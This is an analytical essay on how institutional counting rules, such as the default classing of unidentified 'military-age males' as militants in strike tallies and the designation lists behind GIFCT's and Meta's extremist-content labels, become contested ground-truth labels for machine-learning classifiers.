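# Training AI on labels that encode a contested institutional definition

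## How an institution's definition becomes a training label

A machine-learning system that sorts people, posts or events into categories usually learns from past cases that someone has already categorized. Often an institution categorized them for its own work, such as an army counting the dead after an airstrike, a social media company removing posts, or a police force recording arrests. The institution needed some definition to do this, and other informed people may reject the one it chose. A model trained on the institution's records learns to reproduce that definition. Testing the model against more records from the same institution won't reveal a problem with the definition, because those records use the same one.

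Most such systems use supervised learning. Developers collect examples that each pair an input, such as the text of an e-mail, with a label, the category that someone attached to it ("spam" or "not spam"). A training program adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its output matches the labels as closely as possible. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, describes how a spam filter learns that messages people marked as spam often contain phrases such as "magic weight loss pill" or come from certain addresses, and applies those correlations to new mail. Before training, developers set aside some of the labelled examples as a test set. They usually measure the model's quality by the share of these examples on which its prediction matches the label.

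No step of that procedure checks the label against reality. Barocas and Selbst (2015) told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* that a computer "necessarily takes its training examples as ground truth", the field's term for labels that developers treat as the right answers. A held-out test set offers little protection against this. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) point out in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that a random split of one dataset can leave the same artefact in both halves, so a model can score well without the competence that people credit it with.

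### From event to label

Several steps lie between an event and the label a model trains on. First, someone may or may not observe the event. An institution then applies a counting rule, the written or unwritten rule it uses to turn facts into a category. It stores the resulting label, often without the facts behind it. Later, developers, perhaps in a different organisation, train a model on the stored labels.

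Each step can change what the model learns, even where nobody has a political stake in the answer. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, give an example from planetary science. The scientists who catalogued fresh impact craters on Mars counted a crater as fresh only if they had images of the spot from before and after the impact. A recent crater in a place that no spacecraft had photographed before the impact would be labelled "not fresh", whatever it looked like, so the label depends on earlier image coverage as well as the crater's age.

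Their other example is a widely used dataset of mushrooms, in which every entry is labeled either "edible" or "poisonous". The labels come from a field guide that listed some mushrooms as of unknown edibility, and the dataset's compiler grouped those with the poisonous ones. This is sensible for anyone planning to eat a mushroom. But the dataset does not record which entries were originally unknown, so a model trained on it learns to classify certain mushrooms of unknown edibility as poisonous, and researchers cannot measure the effect from the data. The compiler had applied a default rule, which is the part of a counting rule that specifies how to record a case when the deciding facts are unknown. Any record with only two categories needs a default rule, even if it is never written down.

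The developers at the end of the chain may have played no part in the earlier steps. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), a study of how data scientists construct the quantity a model is to predict, describes teams that start from data they already have and try to connect it to a goal, rather than design labels for the purpose. A team that works this way adopts the counting rule along with the data.

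### Constructs and proxies

Social scientists met this problem long before machine learning did, and their theory of measurement supplies much of the vocabulary. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) brought that theory into the study of algorithms. A construct is what people want to know about. Researchers can't directly observe many constructs, such as a person's socioeconomic status or a defendant's risk of reoffending, so they have to infer them from what they can observe. A proxy is a recorded outcome that stands in for the construct. Income can serve as a proxy for socioeconomic status, though it understates the status of a wealthy artist who earns little. Even measuring height requires deciding whether to include shoes and hair, and standing height may be the wrong quantity for someone who uses a wheelchair.

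*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes Y*, the unobserved outcome that a human decision-maker cares about, from Y, the recorded proxy that a model predicts in its place. Its examples of Y* and Y include medical need and the cost of care, creditworthiness and loan default, and job performance and a supervisor's review. The two can move in opposite directions. Enrolling a patient in a treatment programme may improve the patient's health but raise their medical costs, which makes them look needier in the record. Cost also depends on access to care. Jacobs and Wallach describe a US model for allocating extra care that used future costs as a proxy for future needs. Black and white patients with comparable past needs had very different past costs, and only 18% of the patients the model selected were Black.

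Collecting more records of the same kind does not close such a gap, as Mukundan and colleagues show with a short probability argument. Let *o* stand for everything on record and *z* for the hidden construct. Any theory of how the two are related is a conditional distribution *q*(*z* | *o*), the probability of each hidden state given the record. Multiplying it by the distribution of the records, *p*(*o*), gives a joint distribution *p*(*o*)*q*(*z* | *o*), which always sums to *p*(*o*) over all values of *z*. Every such theory therefore fits the records equally well. For example, a district with many arrests may have a lot of crime or a lot of police officers, and a researcher cannot tell which from the arrest file alone, however long it grows. Choosing between these explanations requires assumptions or evidence from outside the file.

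Developers must also choose which outcome to predict, called the target variable. An employer who wants software to find "good" applicants must turn "good" into something measurable, and Barocas and Selbst told the commission that there are usually many ways of doing so, "about which reasonable people will disagree". Zuiderveen Borgesius, drawing on the fuller treatment in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016), asks whether a good employee is the one who sells the most or the one who is never late. Suppose that poorer employees live further from work and that traffic delays them more often. Choosing punctuality as the target then puts them at a disadvantage even if they outsell their colleagues. Two firms with identical, accurate personnel files could train models that rank the same applicants differently if they chose different targets.

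### When people dispute the definition itself

The case of the two firms is a different problem from a badly chosen proxy, and a framework from political science distinguishes the two. *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001) describes four levels. At the top is the background concept, which includes all the meanings people attach to a word such as "democracy". Below it is the systematized concept, the definition a researcher adopts. Next come the indicators, meaning the procedure for scoring cases, and finally the scores. In these terms, a counting rule covers the two middle levels, and a label is a score.

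Adcock and Collier use the example of Mexico before 2000, when the party that had long dominated its politics lost the presidency. Suppose a dataset gives the country 5 out of 10 for democracy in those years, and a reader objects. The reader may think the scoring procedure fails to capture the study's definition of democracy, which is a complaint about measurement that better scoring can address. Or the reader may think the definition itself is poor, perhaps because it covers only electoral procedure and leaves out social and economic outcomes. Adcock and Collier place this second objection outside measurement validity, and examining Mexico's elections more carefully would not resolve it.

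Some words permanently attract this second kind of objection. The philosopher W. B. Gallie called the concepts they express "essentially contested". *Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) opens by contrasting two sentences. People may dispute "This picture is painted in oils" because one of them believes it is tempera, but they agree about what the words mean. When they dispute "This picture is a work of art", they are likely to disagree about the proper use of "work of art". Gallie thought such disputes could be genuine and "sustained by perfectly respectable arguments and evidence", even though no argument would end them.

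Under Gallie's conditions, the concept must express a value judgement that credits somebody with an achievement. The achievement must be complex, so that different people can rank its parts differently, and it must be open to revision as circumstances change. Each party must also know that others contest its use of the word. Gallie's model is an imaginary championship in a game like skittles, with no points and no official judges. One team bowls mainly for speed and others for direction or spin, and each team's supporters call it the champion because they believe it plays the game best. A more careful scorekeeper couldn't settle the dispute, because the supporters disagree about what to score.

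"Terrorist" and "extremist" do not strictly meet Gallie's first condition, which requires a concept to describe a valued achievement, because people use them to condemn. They are contested only in the looser sense that Jacobs and Wallach use when they call fairness essentially contested, meaning that it has several understandings, which depend on context and sometimes conflict. That is enough for the problem of labels to arise.

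Gallie also considered the objection that the parties may be using one word for two different things, and would stop arguing if they noticed. Gallie answered that the rival teams all trace their style of play to a common exemplar, which each is trying to live up to. The objection has some force against institutional categories, because agencies that count terrorist attacks may share no such exemplar. If one agency means attacks on civilians and another means any political killing by an armed group, counting the two separately would settle much of their disagreement. Some would probably remain, because a sanction, a deleted post or a published total depends on which cases are called terrorist attacks.

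Jacobs and Wallach treat contestedness as part of a measure's validity, whereas Adcock and Collier put it outside. The disagreement is minor, and in practice both approaches require the researcher to say which understanding is in use before anyone can judge whether the labels are good. Jacobs and Wallach also argue that a debate between understandings is a debate about values and should be conducted openly as one. If it takes place indirectly, through the choice of a formula, the people the system affects are the least able to join in.

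### Factual error and definitional disagreement

In one news report, gunmen shoot dead a senior army general outside his home, and a newly formed militant group claims the killing online. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) had language models label this report under two definitions of terrorism. The killing is terrorism under the definition that Leonard Weinberg and colleagues proposed in 2004. It is not terrorism under Alex Schmid's 2012 definition, because Schmid holds that the main direct victims of terrorism are in general civilians and not armed forces. This is definitional disagreement, a difference in labels that remains when everyone agrees on the facts.

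Now suppose the reporter had misidentified the victim, who was actually a shopkeeper living next door to the general. An annotator applying Schmid's definition would have entered "not terrorism," believing the victim was a soldier. That label would be a factual error, wrong even under the annotator's own rule, and a second reporter could correct it. If the victim really was the general, a second reporter would find no such error to correct.

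So more careful labelling does not settle a dispute over a definition. A hundred well-trained annotators could agree unanimously when applying Schmid's definition to the general, and another hundred could do the same with Weinberg's. Their agreement would show that each group had followed its definition. *Measurement in the Age of AI* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026), a lecture for economists, distinguishes checking whether a definition captures the concept a researcher needs from checking whether a procedure applies the definition correctly. The second check takes the definition as fixed, so it cannot also test it.

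A model's accuracy doesn't show whether its labels are the right ones either. Högberg and colleagues describe a team that trained a classifier to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain and reached 74% accuracy. The team then merged the types into five broader classes, relabeled the same pixels and reached 92%. The new labels were easier to predict, but whether they were the right ones depended on what the people choosing a rover's landing site needed to tell apart.

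In real records, a single label can have both problems. Suppose the report had not identified the victim, and the institution routinely recorded unidentified victims of such attacks as soldiers. If the dead man was in fact the shopkeeper, the entry is a factual error, and the institution's own standards would require it to correct the entry once it learned who he was. Whether it should count unidentified victims as soldiers in the meantime is a question about the rule, which identifying one victim does not answer. A critic could accept every correction the institution made and still object to the rule.

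Contested definitions enter training data by different routes. Signature strikes attack unidentified people because their behaviour fits a pattern, and a default rule determines whether the unidentified dead are recorded as "militants". Moderation of terrorist material online uses a list of designated groups together with deeming rules, which treat one observable thing as conclusive proof of another, so a particular word may be enough to make a post "extremist content". In criminal risk assessment, the definition enters through enforcement records. COMPAS, a scoring tool used in US courts, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, so a "high-risk defendant" is someone the tool predicts the police will arrest again.

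## "Militant": a rule that classifies the unidentified dead

An army that counts the people it kills usually sorts them into militants (or "combatants") and civilians. Doing this correctly requires knowing who each person was. After many US airstrikes nobody in the government knew, so the government labeled the dead by a default rule.

US officials distinguish targeted strikes, which are aimed at a particular person, from signature strikes, which are based on behaviour that officials associate with armed groups. Zenko's *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes* traces the policy of signature strikes to early 2008, when the Bush administration began letting operators fire on convoys that looked like those of fleeing al-Qaeda or Taliban leaders, without confirming who was in them. The standard soon loosened, and one official recalled that "If it seemed reasonable, you could hit it." The CIA's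 deputy director later told President Obama that the agency could see many "military-age males" associated with terrorist activity but did not necessarily know who they were. Obama disliked the answer but let the strikes continue in Pakistan, and in April 2012 he approved them in Yemen.

Some people in the government distrusted the signatures. *Why the U.S. Doesn’t Always Know Who It’s Killing in Drone Strikes* (Childress and Boghani, 2015) repeats a senior official's joke to The New York Times, in which "three guys doing jumping jacks" are mistaken for a terrorist training camp.

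Sex and age strongly influenced these decisions. In November 2002 the CIA followed Abu Ali al-Harithi, an al-Qaeda planner, as his party left a compound in Yemen with the men in one car and the women in another. "If the women hadn't gotten into another car, we wouldn't have fired," an official said. The agency killed al-Harithi and five other men, one of them a US citizen, without being sure who was travelling with him.

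The term "military-age male" has no fixed meaning. Zenko reports that US military doctrine does not define it, and that in parts of Afghanistan a similar term covered every male between 15 and 70. *'Military Age Males' in US Drone Strikes*, by the British research charity Action on Armed Violence, uses it for all males over 16.

### The rule reported in 2012

In May 2012 Jo Becker and Scott Shane of The New York Times reported, citing several officials, that the Obama administration's method for tallying the dead "in effect counts all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants" unless explicit intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. Counterterrorism officials defended this as simple logic, saying that people in an area of known terrorist activity, or with a senior al-Qaeda operative, "are probably up to no good".

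The exception is narrow. Someone has to gather evidence that establishes an unidentified dead man's innocence, often in a place that US investigators cannot visit. Evidence that only raises doubt is not enough, and if nobody investigates, he remains classified as a combatant.

The officials' defence also rests on a probability, which the record omits. Suppose six in ten of the unidentified men in such places were fighters. "Probably up to no good" would be a fair description of each man, but the rule would count the other four as combatants too. "Up to no good" is also a looser test than fighting for an armed group, because it covers a smuggler or a man who sheltered a wanted relative.

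The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British news organisation, noted at the time that the formula seemed to date from the Bush administration and that some officials had taken their objections to the White House. One critic complained that colleagues "count the corpses and they're not really sure who they are". All of this comes from anonymous officials. The words "in effect" also suggest that the reporters were describing how the counting worked in practice and may not have seen a written instruction.

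### The official reply

A year later the White House published *U.S. Policy Standards and Procedures for the Use of Force in Counterterrorism*, a summary of its rules for strikes outside war zones. The rules required "near certainty" that a strike would not injure or kill non-combatants, so the definition of a non-combatant now affected which strikes officials could approve as well as how they counted the dead afterwards. In a footnote that addressed the Times report without naming it, the White House wrote that males of military age "may be non-combatants" and that not all of those near a target "are deemed to be combatants".

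In another article now on the Airwars website, the Bureau suggested that this might mark "a major sea-change". But the footnote rules out very little, because the rule reported in the Times also did not count every man near a target as a combatant. It made an exception for men whom intelligence later cleared. The White House did not specify how officials should record a man about whom they knew nothing. Childress and Boghani point out that the summary also left "combatant" open to interpretation by the officials who authorized strikes.

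In January 2015 the CIA struck a compound that it believed belonged to al-Qaeda, without knowing exactly who was inside. The strike killed two hostages, the American development expert Warren Weinstein and the Italian aid worker Giovanni Lo Porto. Obama acknowledged them as civilians that April and said that the operation had been "fully consistent with the guidelines". The government corrected the record because it learned who the two men were. Correcting the record for an unnamed villager killed in the same building would also have required someone to establish his identity.

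The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, released the government's first overall count in July 2016. Its *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016) covers 473 strikes between January 2009 and December 2015, excluding those in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. It gives 2,372 to 2,581 combatant deaths and 64 to 116 non-combatant deaths, so non-combatants were between 2% and 5% of the total.

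ODNI defined non-combatants as people whom an attacker may not target under international law. The definition excludes anyone who belongs to a party to an armed conflict, anyone taking a direct part in hostilities, and anyone "targetable in the exercise of U.S. national self-defense". ODNI repeated the 2013 footnote on men of military age and added that its non-combatant range included deaths where there was "an insufficient basis" for judging the person a combatant. As written, this reverses the default that the Times had described. Its practical effect depends on how much evidence an analyst needed to judge someone a combatant, which ODNI did not state. ODNI mentioned some signs of membership in an armed group, such as giving or carrying out orders, but did not say whether being a man near a target counted as evidence.

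Independent groups, working mainly from media reports and some field research, estimated much higher numbers of civilian deaths. ODNI acknowledged estimates from just over 200 to slightly more than 900. AOAV cites the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's range of 380 to 801. It also compares the total numbers of dead, 2,436 by the low end of the official figures and 2,753 by the Bureau's. These totals are fairly close, which suggests that the two sides disagreed less about how many people had died than about who they were.

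AOAV attributes the gap to the military-age category. That is plausible, but ODNI said that its analysts had intelligence outsiders lacked and that armed groups planted false reports in the local press. If either accounts for the gap, the independent groups made factual errors. The self-defence clause suggests a disagreement over definitions, because a critic could know everything the CIA knew about a man and still deny that the US could lawfully target him. ODNI published no strike-by-strike figures, so nobody outside the government could work out how much each explanation contributed.

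In *Q&A with the Pentagon about Battle Damage Assessments*, the journalist Charlie Savage noted that two strikes alone seemed to account for the low end of the official range of non-combatant deaths. A 2009 strike in Yemen reportedly killed 41 Bedouins camped beside an al-Qaeda site, and a 2011 strike in Pakistan killed between 26 and 48 people, most of them thought to be villagers discussing a mining dispute. Savage suspected that the Pentagon had classed the Bedouins as combatants because they sold food to the militants, and he asked it about a hypothetical case like theirs. The Pentagon answered that people who support an armed group without fighting for it are non-combatants, even if they are inside the target and know the risk. Savage concluded that his theory was probably wrong. The answer did not explain the low figure, however, and it came from the Pentagon, whereas the CIA had carried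 out the strike in Pakistan.

### "Enemy killed in action"

Neither the 2013 standards nor the 2016 count covered Afghanistan. Evidence about labelling there comes from the Drone Papers, classified documents that an intelligence source leaked to the US news site The Intercept. The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush* uses them to describe Operation Haymaker, a campaign in north-east Afghanistan in 2012 and early 2013. The military aimed each strike at a particular person, so these were not signature strikes, but many of the dead were people it hadn't been looking for.

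Over five months, 27 airstrikes killed 155 people, and the military recorded them as EKIA, "enemy killed in action". Nineteen of the dead were "jackpots", the military's word for an intended target. Over 14 months, the airstrikes killed 219 people and produced at least 35 jackpots. The source said of the rest that "They label them EKIA" unless evidence proved that a dead person was not a military-age male, or was one but not an enemy fighter. This default is even broader than the one in the Times, because it also covers people whose age and sex nobody had established.

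In November 2012, the military recorded a man killed in a drone strike as an enemy before confirming who he was. Analysts took him to be Qari Munib, a Taliban subcommander. The summary written afterwards listed the identification as "pending" and the number of enemies killed as one. Five days after the strike, NATO announced that Afghan and coalition troops had killed Munib in an operation the previous day. The Intercept could not establish whether the drone had killed Munib or someone else.

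The totals come from the documents, but the account of the rule depends on one anonymous source. The people who were not jackpots were not necessarily civilians, since a Taliban commander's companions may well be Taliban. The figures show how many labels the military assigned to people it had not set out to kill, but not how many of those labels were wrong.

News organisations then repeated such labels without explaining the rule behind them. In a 2014 commentary, The Intercept collected headlines such as "U.S. Drone in Northwest Pakistan Kills 6 Militants", published two years after the Times reported how officials used the category. It also cited the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's finding that fewer than 4% of the dead were named in available records as members of al-Qaeda. Some of the others surely belonged to the Taliban or similar groups, but readers of the headlines could not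 tell which "militants" had been identified rather than labelled by default.

### People on boats

In September 2025 the US began attacking boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that it accuses of carrying drugs. The Pentagon calls the people on board "narco-terrorists". That December, its spokesperson counted 21 strikes and 82 narco-terrorists killed (Olay, 2025, *Pentagon Provides Update on Operation Southern Spear*). US Southern Command still used the label when a strike killed six people on 30 November 2026, but gave no names or nationalities, according to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026). It was the 73rd strike the military had disclosed. The Associated Press counted at least 246 dead in total.

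Pentagon officials explained the rule to members of Congress in October 2025. According to Representative Sara Jacobs, who attended, they said they did not need to identify the people on a boat and "just need to show a connection" to a designated terrorist organisation or an affiliate (The Intercept, *Trump Administration Admits It Doesn’t Know Who Exactly It’s Killing*, 2025). The Week's *Pentagon unable to name boat strike casualties* reports from the same briefing that the connection could be "as much as three hops away", where a hop usually means one step along a chain of contacts. The officials also said they could not detain or try the survivors of one attack because they lacked the evidence a court would require. The Pentagon nevertheless classed survivors as "unprivileged belligerents", fighters with no right to prisoner-of-war status.

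In August 2026 the Pentagon, which the administration has renamed the Department of War, sent Congress its *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026), covering 2025. According to the report, Southern Command found no incident in which its operations "more likely than not" caused civilian casualties. This standard is itself a default rule, because an incident with a 40% chance of having killed a civilian adds nothing to the count. The department also leaves out civilians who have lost their legal protection by taking part in hostilities.

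Some reports call the same people civilians. *Total Whitewash* (Turse, 2026) counts more than 120 civilians killed in the 2025 boat strikes, and *The U.S. Has Killed 227 Civilians in Boat Strikes* (Turse, 2026) applies the word to everyone the campaign had killed by September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) says at least 221 of the deaths amount to extrajudicial executions.

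This dispute is mostly about definitions. The administration holds that it is in an armed conflict with the drug groups. Its critics reply that no such conflict exists, which would make even a proven smuggler a civilian suspected of a crime. Finding cocaine on every boat would not settle this disagreement. But some of the labels may also be factually wrong. Turse reports that a senior officer said in a classified briefing that some of the people killed in the first attack may have been victims of human trafficking. If so, "narco-terrorist" was presumably the wrong label for them even by the administration's standards.

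In the same annual report, the Pentagon acknowledges that three airstrikes in Yemen in April 2025 killed 153 civilians, and says it was still assessing 15 other incidents. The Yemen Data Project, an independent monitor, counts at least 238 civilians killed in the whole campaign. The report's entry for a strike near Saada also contains a factual error, as the table lists 68 people killed and 47 injured but the paragraph below it swaps the two numbers.

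A label can take years to change. US Africa Command had acknowledged that an airstrike near El Burr, Somalia, in April 2018 killed two civilians, a woman and a child. In 2025, after civil society groups supplied information, it re-examined the footage, conducted more interviews and added a third civilian, a teenage male, to the count. The department does not state how it had recorded him before then.

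### Two counts from one army

Israel's army has produced two counts of the militants it killed in Gaza, one nearly twice as large as the other. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a 2025 investigation with the Hebrew-language site Local Call and the Guardian, describes both.

The larger count came from Southern Command, which estimated in late 2024, without a list of names, that the army had killed about 17,000 militants. A security official explained that such figures relied largely on officers' reports from the field, so a commander who said he had killed five terrorists added five to the total. The army's public totals, based on such estimates, fell from 13,000 to 12,000 within a week in February 2024, and from 17,000 that August to 14,000 two months later. A running total of deaths can fall only if someone removes entries or changes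 the counting method.

The smaller count came from the Military Intelligence Directorate, known as Aman. Its database listed 47,653 people it considered active in the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. By May 2025 Aman had marked 7,330 of them as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, 8,900 in all. A source familiar with the database said a specific piece of intelligence supported each death marked as certain. The army confirmed the database existed, and several intelligence sources said the army regarded it as the only authoritative tally.

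There is evidence that field reports counted civilians as militants. A battalion in Rafah recorded all of the roughly 100 people it had killed as "terrorists", though one of its officers testified that all but two were unarmed. His testimony undermines a label that depended on the soldiers' impression, although unarmed people were not necessarily civilians. The Israeli newspaper Haaretz examined a separate army claim that one division had killed 200 "terrorists", and found that only 10 could be verified as Hamas operatives. "People are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death," an intelligence source who had accompanied troops told reporters. Itzhak Brik, a retired general, blamed the practice of treating the number killed as a measure of success.

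The database has the opposite weakness. It omits Hamas and Islamic Jihad members whom the army killed but could not name, and people who fought without formally belonging to either group. It also omits Hamas politicians such as mayors, whom Israel considers legitimate targets, though +972 Magazine disputes that this is lawful. The first two groups are real fighters, but whether the politicians count as militants depends on the definition. Because of these omissions, intelligence sources expected the true number of militant deaths to be higher than 8,900.

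To estimate the civilian share, the reporters compared the database with the Gaza Health Ministry's total of 53,000 deaths as of May 2025, which does not separate fighters from civilians. Subtracting the database's 8,900 militant deaths leaves 44,100 civilians, or 83%. Counting only the militant deaths listed as certain gives 86%. The estimate of 17,000 militants killed would give 68%, but it is months older than the ministry's total.

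The subtraction also treats everyone killed who is not marked dead in the database as a civilian by default, including any fighter the army could not name. If 5,000 such fighters were among the 53,000, the civilian share would be 74%. But studies suggest that the ministry missed many deaths, and adding mostly civilian deaths to the total would raise the share. The "at least" in the headline is correct only if the missing civilians outweigh the missing fighters, and neither number is known. The reporters also received only the totals, without the names or the intelligence behind them, and could not verify the captured documents that Aman had reportedly used to draw up its list. In December 2024, officials of the two groups gave the Palestinian analyst Muhammad Shehada a similar figure of about 6,500 members lost, including political staff.

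When +972 Magazine and Local Call approached the army in late July, it did not dispute the figures and described the count as a complex process that drew on many intelligence sources. Three weeks later, when the Guardian asked about the same data, the army said it wished to "rephrase" its answer. It called the figures "incorrect" and said they did not reflect the data in its systems, but gave no other numbers. A spokesperson did not immediately explain why the answers differed.

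### A hundred deaths under three rules

An invented example shows how much the treatment of unidentified people can change a count. Suppose an army kills 100 people. Investigators identify 40 as fighters, all adult men. Another 15 are women and children, none of whom fought. The other 45 are men nobody can identify. Twenty of these men did fight, but the record keepers don't know that. The true count is therefore 60 militants and 40 civilians.

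| Counting rule | Militants | Civilians | Unknown | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default: unidentified men are militants | 85 | 15 | – | 25 civilians recorded as militants |
| Named-only: a militant must be an identified fighter | 40 | 60 | – | 20 fighters recorded as civilians |
| Three-way: unidentified men are "unknown" | 40 | 15 | 45 | None, but 45 undecided |
| Actual split | 60 | 40 | – | – |

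The default rule puts the civilian share at 15% and the named-only rule puts it at 60%, from the same bodies and evidence. Both figures are wrong. The named-only rule mislabels slightly fewer men here, but only because of the number of fighters chosen for the example. If *k* of the 45 unidentified men fought, the default rule produces 45 − *k* wrong labels and the named-only rule produces *k*, so the default rule is more accurate if 23 or more fought. Nobody can determine *k* from the records, so choosing either rule means guessing how many of the unidentified men fought, and the published total does not show that guess.

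The default rule also makes sex and age perfect predictors of the label, because it records every adult man as a militant and everyone else as a civilian. That matters if developers use such records to build a system that picks out suspected militants, as the American program SKYNET and Israel's Lavender were meant to do.

The three-way rule supports a weaker conclusion, that between 40 and 85 of the dead were militants. It still requires a decision about how much evidence identifies a fighter. But readers can calculate both of the other counts from the three-way figures, by adding the 45 unidentified men to either the militants or the civilians, while they cannot recover the 45 from "85 militants, 15 civilians" alone.

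## "Extremist content": designation lists and rules about words

Technology companies deciding whether a video is terrorist content often check whether the group that made it is on a list of banned groups, as well as judging what the video shows and what it urges people to do. The label then depends on whoever drew up the list. Two videos with the same message can get different labels because only one was made by a listed group.

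### A shared database of fingerprints

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) is a non-profit organisation through which technology companies share information about terrorist material. Four companies founded it in 2017, and by the end of 2025 it had 39 members, according to its *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026).

Many of these companies use a shared database of hashes. A hash is a number that a program computes from a file to identify it. Companies can compare hashes without exchanging the files, and nobody can rebuild a file from its hash. According to GIFCT's website, a cryptographic hash identifies only exact copies, while a perceptual hash also detects files that look alike.

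The main perceptual method for images is PDQ, which Facebook developed and GIFCT (2021) describes in a report on widening the database. PDQ shrinks the picture, converts it to grey, and applies a discrete cosine transform, which expresses the picture as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns of light and dark. It then converts the result into 256 bits. To compare two pictures, a program counts the positions at which their bits differ. A slightly altered copy differs from the original in far fewer positions than an unrelated picture does.

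When a member finds terrorist material on its platform, it can add the material's hash to the database with labels describing the content. If someone uploads a copy to another company's platform, that company can find the match and decide under its own rules whether to remove the post.

GIFCT's database finds copies of material that somebody has already labelled, but it does not predict labels for new material. GIFCT does not describe members using the hashed files to train classifiers. To do so, members would need the original files, which each company keeps for a limited time.

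### From a UN list to a test of behaviour

The founding companies had no agreed definition of terrorism, so they set two conditions for adding an image or video. A member had to have removed it as terrorist content, and its producer had to be on the UN Security Council's Consolidated Sanctions List. Under the second condition, no company could add a video from an unlisted group, however violent the video was. In practice, nearly all the hashes concerned al-Qaeda, the Taliban, Islamic State and other groups that the UN had listed.

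The first exception followed the March 2019 attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, which the gunman livestreamed. GIFCT began to admit footage made by attackers or their accomplices, but only if it had formally declared an incident. Members could then share hashes of the Christchurch video, but still not of the gunman's manifesto, which the man who attacked a Walmart in El Paso later that year cited as an inspiration. They also could not share hashes of the manifesto of Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011. Both manifestos were written by far-right attackers who were not on the UN list, and the database did not accept PDFs.

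In July 2021, labels tied to the UN list covered 93.3% of the hashed material. The other 6.7% came from three attacks in Christchurch, New Zealand; Halle, Germany; and Glendale, Arizona.

GIFCT then decided to add attackers' manifestos, branded propaganda and links to terrorist material. GIFCT's *HSDB Taxonomy* (2022) sets out the resulting rule. Material from a group on the UN list or from a declared incident is still eligible. Anything else has to pass a test of behaviour with four conditions:

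- The producer is not a government body.
- A logo, slogan or similar marker ties the material to a violent group or movement.
- Hatred of people for a characteristic such as race, religion or nationality is central to that group's ideology.
- The material itself calls for violence.

GIFCT describes this as a move from lists to behaviour, but it still relies heavily on lists. It chose particular manifestos and publications with the help of experts. The links come from Tech Against Terrorism, a UN-backed initiative that flags material from Islamic State, al-Qaeda and far-right groups designated by the "Five Eyes" governments (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand).

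### Groups missing from the list

GIFCT acknowledged a problem with the original rule in its 2021 report. The consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) had assessed GIFCT's effect on human rights and found that the people it consulted widely believed the database reflected discrimination in counterterrorism, with too much attention to Islamist material and too little to white supremacist material. On its website, GIFCT says that widening the rule helps to address "the Islamist extremist-bias that currently exists in the larger counterterrorism field". GIFCT thus attributes the bias to the field as a whole, but it brought that bias into the database through its own rule.

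Raffish (2021), in *Defining the Delta Between Hashed Terrorist Content and All Terrorist Content*, named some groups missing from the UN list, including Hezbollah, the Continuity Irish Republican Army, Shining Path and the neo-Nazi Atomwaffen Division. The Russian Imperial Movement was missing too, although the US had designated it. The UN list records decisions to impose sanctions, and a group can meet the Security Council's working definition of terrorism without facing sanctions.

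Content from a group that no government has listed can now enter the database in two ways, both narrow. The first is through an attack for which GIFCT declares the kind of incident that lets companies add the attacker's footage. In 2025 GIFCT and its members shared information about 113 violent incidents. GIFCT activated its response for 14, and only two of these, stabbings in Finland and Russia, allowed companies to add footage. The second way is to meet the test of behaviour. An anonymous call to murder with no logo or slogan would fail this test. A Maoist group's call to kill landlords would probably fail too, because class is not among the characteristics GIFCT names. A national army's call to kill civilians fails because a government produced it.

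Absence from the database can easily become a label. Suppose a developer had used the originals of everything in the 2021 database as the positive class, meaning the examples a model should learn to detect, and treated all other posts as negative. A neo-Nazi video urging people to murder worshippers would have been in the negative class along with holiday photographs, although nobody had judged it harmless.

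It is hard to tell how far the imbalance has shrunk. At the end of 2025 the database held about 2.4 million hashes of roughly 408,000 distinct items. About 92% of the hashes had labels for behaviour, mostly "glorification of terrorist acts", and GIFCT does not break these down by ideology. Hash counts are also a poor guide to the variety of material. A single killing in Udaipur, India, accounts for 119,764 hashes, about 5% of the total, presumably because many altered copies of the attackers' video circulated.

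Members can record whether they agree with a hash's labels and inclusion. They had done so for about 2% of hashes, which they chose themselves, and nearly always agreed. Their agreement shows at most that companies apply the rule consistently.

### Meta's list and the word "shaheed"

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, managed GIFCT's database until GIFCT took it over (GIFCT, 2022). Meta also keeps its own list of dangerous organisations and individuals, which affects what classifiers learn. According to Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024), the company uses its reviewers' decisions to train its classifiers and to improve the lists of known material that its matching tools search for. Any rule the reviewers follow can therefore affect the training data.

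Meta's list is secret, but the company showed the top tier to the Oversight Board, a body it set up to review its moderation and whose rulings bind it on individual posts but not on policy. The Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”*, published in March 2024, explains that Meta's list is at least as extensive as the US government lists it draws on, which cover foreign terrorist organisations, "specially designated global terrorists" and drug kingpins. When the US government adds a group, Meta's reviewers may have to label posts about it differently even though the posts have not changed. Meta will not consider removing anyone who is still on one of those US lists, even a group that has given up violence (Meta, 2024).

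Meta now divides its list into two tiers. The lower tier includes armed groups that fight soldiers or the state without intentionally targeting civilians. This distinction resembles Schmid's definition of terrorism, under which killing an army general did not count. But the top tier includes groups on the US lists, so a US designation can matter more than whom a group attacks.

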